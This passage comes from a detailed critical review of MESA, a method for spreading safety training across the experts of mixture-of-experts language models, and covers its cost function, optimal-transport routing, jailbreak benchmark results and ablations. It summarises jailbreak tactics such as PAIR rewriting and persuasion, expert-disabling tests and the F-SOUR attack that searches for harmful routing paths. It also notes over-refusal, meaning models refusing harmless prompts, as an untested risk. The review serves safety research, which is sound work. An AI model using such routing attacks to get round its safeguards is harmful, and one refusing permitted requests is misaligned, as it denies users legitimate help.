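Sun and colleagues take this premise from *SAFEX* and add two observations. Safety prompts used a narrower set of experts than general prompts did. In most settings, disabling the five or ten experts most active on safety prompts made a model less safe than disabling random experts did.

Neither observation is conclusive. General prompts cover more subjects than harmful ones, so they would activate more experts even if no expert were related to safety. Randomly chosen experts are often ones the router seldom picks, so disabling them changes less of the computation, whatever their role.

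One result counts against the premise that safety rests on a few experts. On the harder jailbreaks, disabling random experts made Qwen3-30B-A3B substantially less safe. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of alternative routes, but if only a few experts kept the model safe on these prompts, a random choice would usually miss them.

### Choosing which experts to train

To decide which experts should share the work, the researchers trained different groups and compared the effects. Training the experts most used on safety prompts did little harm but brought limited gains, probably because these experts already support refusals. When the researchers trained the experts least used on safety prompts, the model lost much of its general ability. They attribute this loss to the router having to redirect so much traffic. The experts most used on general prompts could also be trained with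 little harm, but those least used were easily damaged.

The researchers then ranked all the experts by their use on a mixture of 500 safety prompts and 500 general ones. The experts most used on safety prompts were at the very top. Those most used on general prompts were mostly in the upper middle, and the fragile ones were at the bottom. MESA therefore prefers the upper middle, which the conference slides by Sun and colleagues call the "shoulder region". It expresses this preference as a cost for training each expert:

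$$C(f) = \frac{1}{(f+a)(100-f)^2}$$

Here *f* is the expert's rank as a percentage, from 0 for the most used to 100 for the least used. The constant *a* limits the penalty for the most used experts. Without it, the top expert's penalty would be infinite. The table uses *a* = 20, the value chosen for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

| Rank *f* | *f* + 20 | (100 − *f*)² | Cost, in millionths | Cost relative to rank 20 |
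|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10,000 | 5.0 | 1.28 |
| 20 | 40 | 6,400 | 3.9 | 1 |
| 80 | 100 | 400 | 25.0 | 6.4 |

The penalty is lowest at rank (100 − 2*a*)/3, which is 20 in this case and about 27 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, where *a* is 10. It is much steeper at the bottom of the ranking than at the top.

### Moving the load at least cost

Picking the experts with the lowest costs would ignore how the model already uses them. MESA instead uses *optimal transport*, the mathematics of moving a quantity from one arrangement to another as cheaply as possible. The textbook example is shovelling heaps of earth into holes. In MESA, the quantity is each expert's share of the work. For a single layer, the method looks for new shares $\pi_i$ that minimise

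$$\sum_i \pi_i C_i + \epsilon\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, P)$$

where $P$ is the original usage. The first term is the total cost. The second is the KL divergence, the same measure of drift as in SafeMoE-Fine-tuning. The constant ε sets the balance between the two. If the only other condition is that the shares add up to 1, the solution is

$$\pi_i \propto P_i \, e^{-C_i/\epsilon}$$

Suppose that experts A, B and C have the three ranks in the table and original shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If ε equals B's cost, the new shares are about 0.49, 0.51 and 0.00. B gains nearly all of C's share and a little of A's, and becomes the first choice for safety training. If ε is ten times as large, the shares are 0.51, 0.42 and 0.06, and A stays first. The value of ε therefore determines how strongly MESA favors the upper-middle ranks, but the paper doesn't report that value.

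The full calculation covers all layers at once and also fixes the row and column totals in the table of shares. The standard Sinkhorn algorithm rescales rows and columns in turn until the totals match. MESA then trains the 15% of experts with the largest shares in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and the top 10% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. For Qwen, that is about 614 experts, compared with the 12 that SAFEX disabled. *Selective Sinkhorn Routing for Improved Sparse Mixture of Experts* uses the same mathematics to assign tokens to experts so that the work is balanced among them.

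### Two targets for the router

Experts that have learned to refuse are of little use if harmful requests don't reach them. MESA therefore trains the router together with the selected experts, and gives it a different target for each half of the training data. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(x) \,\|\, P_\phi(x)\big)$$

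$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the ordinary loss for imitating safe answers, $P_\phi(x)$ is the current router's output for the input *x*, and γ is 1 for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Qwen. For a safety prompt, the transport calculation starts from the original router's output and produces the target $\pi^*(x)$. For a general prompt, MESA sets all the costs to zero, so the target is the original output.

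SafeMoE-Fine-tuning keeps harmful requests on their original route, whereas MESA moves them and keeps ordinary prompts where they were.

A prompt's dataset determines its target during training, but in use the router has only the token vectors. The worried parent's question about cleaners probably resembles the safety prompts more than the general ones, so the router may send it to experts just trained to refuse.

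MESA also updates the experts and the router on the refusal loss at the same time, which RASA's separate phases are meant to avoid. The routing targets limit how far the router can move, but they don't rule out the alignment shortcut.

### What is proved and what is assumed

Sun and colleagues call MESA "mathematically rigorous" in their lay summary. That is fair for the transport step, which has exactly one best solution once the costs and ε are fixed. The costs have less support, because they rest on two theorems, some experiments and a choice of formula.

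According to the theorem about the router, the change in the router's weights needed to shift its choices by a given amount grows at least as fast as $p^{-1/2}$, where *p* is the probability that it picks a given expert. An expert with a share of 0.01% would therefore need at least about ten times as large a change as one with a share of 1%. But the proof uses an approximation of the router's behaviour that holds only for small changes. For large ones, the softmax gives the exact answer. If the other scores stay the same, raising an expert's share to 10% takes an increase in its score of 2.4 from 1% and 7.0 from 0.01%, which is about three times as much. Rarely used experts are thus harder to activate, but for large changes the difference is smaller than the theorem implies.

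The other theorem concerns damage to general abilities. It limits the expected increase in the model's error when training changes an expert's weights by $\Delta\theta$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mathcal{L}_g] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2\, \bar p\, \Lambda$$

Here $\bar p$ is how often the model uses the expert, and Λ is the curvature, or how sharply the error rises as the weights change. Sun and colleagues conclude that rarely used experts are dangerous to train, but this follows only if curvature grows faster than use declines. They assume it does by making Λ proportional to $\bar p^{-s}$ with *s* above 1, but report no measurement of *s*.

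The conclusion reverses if the assumption is wrong. With *s* = 1.5, the limit for an expert used on 0.01% of tokens is ten times as high as for one used on 1%. With *s* = 0.5, it is a tenth as high, and the rarely used expert would be safer to train. The theorem also gives only an upper limit, so a high value doesn't prove that much damage will occur.

The researchers also chose the cost formula, taking the simplest one that penalises the most used experts mildly and the least used heavily. When they tested alternatives on Qwen, a formula that simply favours the most used experts lowered the safety score from 99.1% to 98.2% on WildJailbreak and from 98.5% to 92.5% on Strata. This is some evidence for avoiding the most used experts, at least on Strata.

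### Results on two models

WildJailbreak, introduced in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), combines harmful requests with tactics taken from real jailbreak attempts. Strata is short for *Strata-Sword* (2025), a set of Chinese and English jailbreaks graded by how much reasoning they require. Both scores are the percentage of answers that a safety-grading model judged safe. The other columns give accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (MBPP+) and graduate science (GPQA).

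GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. STAIR-DPO teaches a model to reason about safety and then to prefer better answers. The SAFEX-based method trains small adapters on 15 experts.

| Version | DeepSeek: WildJailbreak | DeepSeek: Strata | DeepSeek: GSM8K | Qwen: WildJailbreak | Qwen: Strata | Qwen: GSM8K | Qwen: MBPP+ | Qwen: GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
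| Original | 43.4 | 70.5 | 56.0 | 75.3 | 88.0 | 96.7 | 75.6 | 54.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.7 | 92.0 | 16.2 | 95.0 | 88.5 | 65.6 | 62.4 | 40.4 |
| GRPO | 44.1 | 64.0 | 59.1 | 94.4 | 96.0 | 96.4 | 76.0 | 52.0 |
| STAIR-DPO | 83.6 | 93.0 | 15.5 | 98.6 | 87.5 | 93.4 | 68.2 | 47.5 |
| SAFEX-based | 64.0 | 81.0 | 63.5 | 96.4 | 91.0 | 96.1 | 61.0 | 44.4 |
| MESA | 90.9 | 95.0 | 66.1 | 97.7 | 99.0 | 96.4 | 69.4 | 49.5 |

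On DeepSeek, MESA more than doubled the WildJailbreak score and was the only method to score well on both safety and mathematics. (The paper's introduction attributes the 90.9 score to Strata, but its results table lists it under WildJailbreak.) Spreading safety over more experts probably contributed little to the rise in GSM8K above the original model's score, since the SAFEX-based method produced most of the same gain.

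MESA's advantage is much smaller on Qwen. STAIR-DPO scored higher than MESA on WildJailbreak, and MESA's programming and science scores fell below the original model's. GRPO, which doesn't take experts into account, scored 3 points lower than MESA for safety on both jailbreak sets but higher on programming and science.

Ordinary fine-tuning is also a weak baseline here. It ran for 500 steps of 256 examples, more than four passes through the 30,000 training examples. A developer who saw the GSM8K score fall from 56% to 16% would probably stop earlier or use a lower learning rate.

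The scores vary between runs. Sun and colleagues ran the method with three samples of prompts for ranking the experts, and DeepSeek's WildJailbreak score averaged 93.6 with a standard deviation of 3.0. The original model's score also varies, from 43.4 in one table to 47.5 in another. The gains on DeepSeek are far larger than this variation, but MESA scored only one point below STAIR-DPO on Qwen, which could be chance. The researchers also chose settings such as *a* and γ using the same benchmarks they report, which somewhat favours MESA.

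The StrongReject results come closer to testing consistency because, judging by the percentages, they seem to cover the same 313 harmful requests in five forms. After MESA, DeepSeek answered safely every time when the requests were plain or used one of three persuasion techniques. With PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request, only 73.5% of its answers were safe. This is a large inconsistency, although it improves on the original model's 52.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better than MESA on PAIR, at 75.1%.

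Sun and colleagues report only a combined Strata score for Chinese and English, so it's unclear from the Strata results whether MESA works equally well in both. Separate scores wouldn't fully settle this, because the benchmark's attacks are tailored to each language instead of translated.

### Which part of the method preserves other abilities

The researchers also trained versions with parts of MESA left out.

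| What training changes | DeepSeek: WildJailbreak | DeepSeek: GSM8K | Qwen: WildJailbreak | Qwen: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router only | 60.2 | 52.9 | 84.4 | 82.0 |
| All experts | 83.0 | 8.3 | 88.5 | 31.2 |
| Selected experts | 76.2 | 51.5 | 92.1 | 36.7 |
| Selected experts and router, no routing targets | 83.1 | 61.0 | 92.4 | 49.2 |
| Full MESA | 90.9 | 66.1 | 97.7 | 96.4 |

Training only the selected experts prevented most of the loss in mathematics on DeepSeek but helped little on Qwen. On Qwen, the routing targets raised the GSM8K score from 49.2% to 96.4%.

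General prompts enter MESA's loss only through the routing targets, so removing the targets also removes half of the training data. Some of the benefit may therefore come from simply including general prompts. The study also has no version that combines the routing targets with all experts or with random ones, so it's unclear how much the cost function and the transport step contribute to the final Qwen result.

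In versions without the targets, transport did better than picking experts from the middle of the ranking. Its GSM8K score was 49% compared with 40% on Qwen, and 61% compared with 59% on DeepSeek.

### The missing test for over-refusal

Neither the main results nor the appendix includes a benchmark for over-refusal. Mathematics and programming problems can't replace one, because they don't resemble harmful requests.

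This gap matters more than usual for a method that changes many experts, because over-refusal rose sharply when Liang and colleagues trained randomly chosen experts. Sun and colleagues' main table would not show a similar rise.

The researchers already had prompts designed to measure exaggerated caution, because WildJailbreak's evaluation set contains 210 harmless prompts that resemble its 2,000 harmful ones. MESA's scores are all multiples of 0.05%, which is consistent with using only the 2,000 harmful prompts.

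### Attacks on the routing

If spreading works, a model should stay safe when an attacker interferes with its experts. In most of the masking tests, MESA stayed safer than both the original model and the SAFEX-based version. The comparison with the SAFEX-based version is a poor test of spreading, though, because that version trained small adapters on 15 experts, while MESA trained every weight in hundreds of experts.

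Sun and colleagues also used F-SOUR, an attack that searches for harmful routes by changing the router's choices token by token. On DeepSeek, it succeeded in 15.4% of cases against the SAFEX-based version, 22.7% against GRPO and never against MESA. The conference slides list only these three methods, but the paper reports that the attack also never succeeded against ordinary fine-tuning or STAIR-DPO, neither of which plans how to distribute safety across experts. MESA therefore resists this attack, but these results don't show that its choice of experts is the reason.

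None of these tests covers someone who downloads the model and fine-tunes it on harmful examples.

### Spreading or targeted repair

MESA and RASA each train roughly 10% to 15% of a model's experts and differ mainly in how they choose them. MESA ranks experts by overall use, whether or not the model answers safely, while RASA ranks them by how much their activity rises when a jailbreak succeeds.

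RASA and MESA also train the router in different directions. RASA moves jailbreaks towards the route the model uses for refusals. If that route depends on a few experts, RASA could make the model rely on them even more. MESA moves harmful requests towards a broader group of experts, but if the experts that produce harmful answers are outside that group, MESA doesn't change them.

MESA appears to generalise better than RASA. Its safety data was mostly direct requests, yet it worked on several kinds of jailbreak, whereas RASA trained on one jailbreak family often failed on another. But ordinary fine-tuning on MESA's data also reached 95% on WildJailbreak with Qwen, so much of this generalisation may come from the data rather than the choice of experts.

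Neither method trains shared experts, and MESA's ranking excludes the shared experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. *SEAL* tested four models and found that, relative to their size, shared experts contained 63% to 89% as many safety-related neurons as routed experts did.

An experiment to decide between MESA and RASA could use Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has no shared experts to complicate the result. Each version of the model would use the same training data and router training, and the same number of experts would be trained. One version would train the experts MESA selects, another would train those RASA selects, and a third would train randomly chosen experts that process as many tokens as the selected ones. The experiment would measure safety on jailbreak families absent from the training data, and how often each version refuses harmless questions, including some in jailbreak formats.

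The tester would then disable more and more of the experts that each version's refusals depend on and, in a separate test, restore the original routing. If concentration is the main weakness, the MESA version should lose its refusals most slowly as the tester disables experts. If unrepaired experts are the main weakness, the RASA version should do best on unfamiliar jailbreaks, and the MESA version should become much less safe with its original routing. If the random version did as well as both, the choice of experts would matter less than either group of researchers believes.
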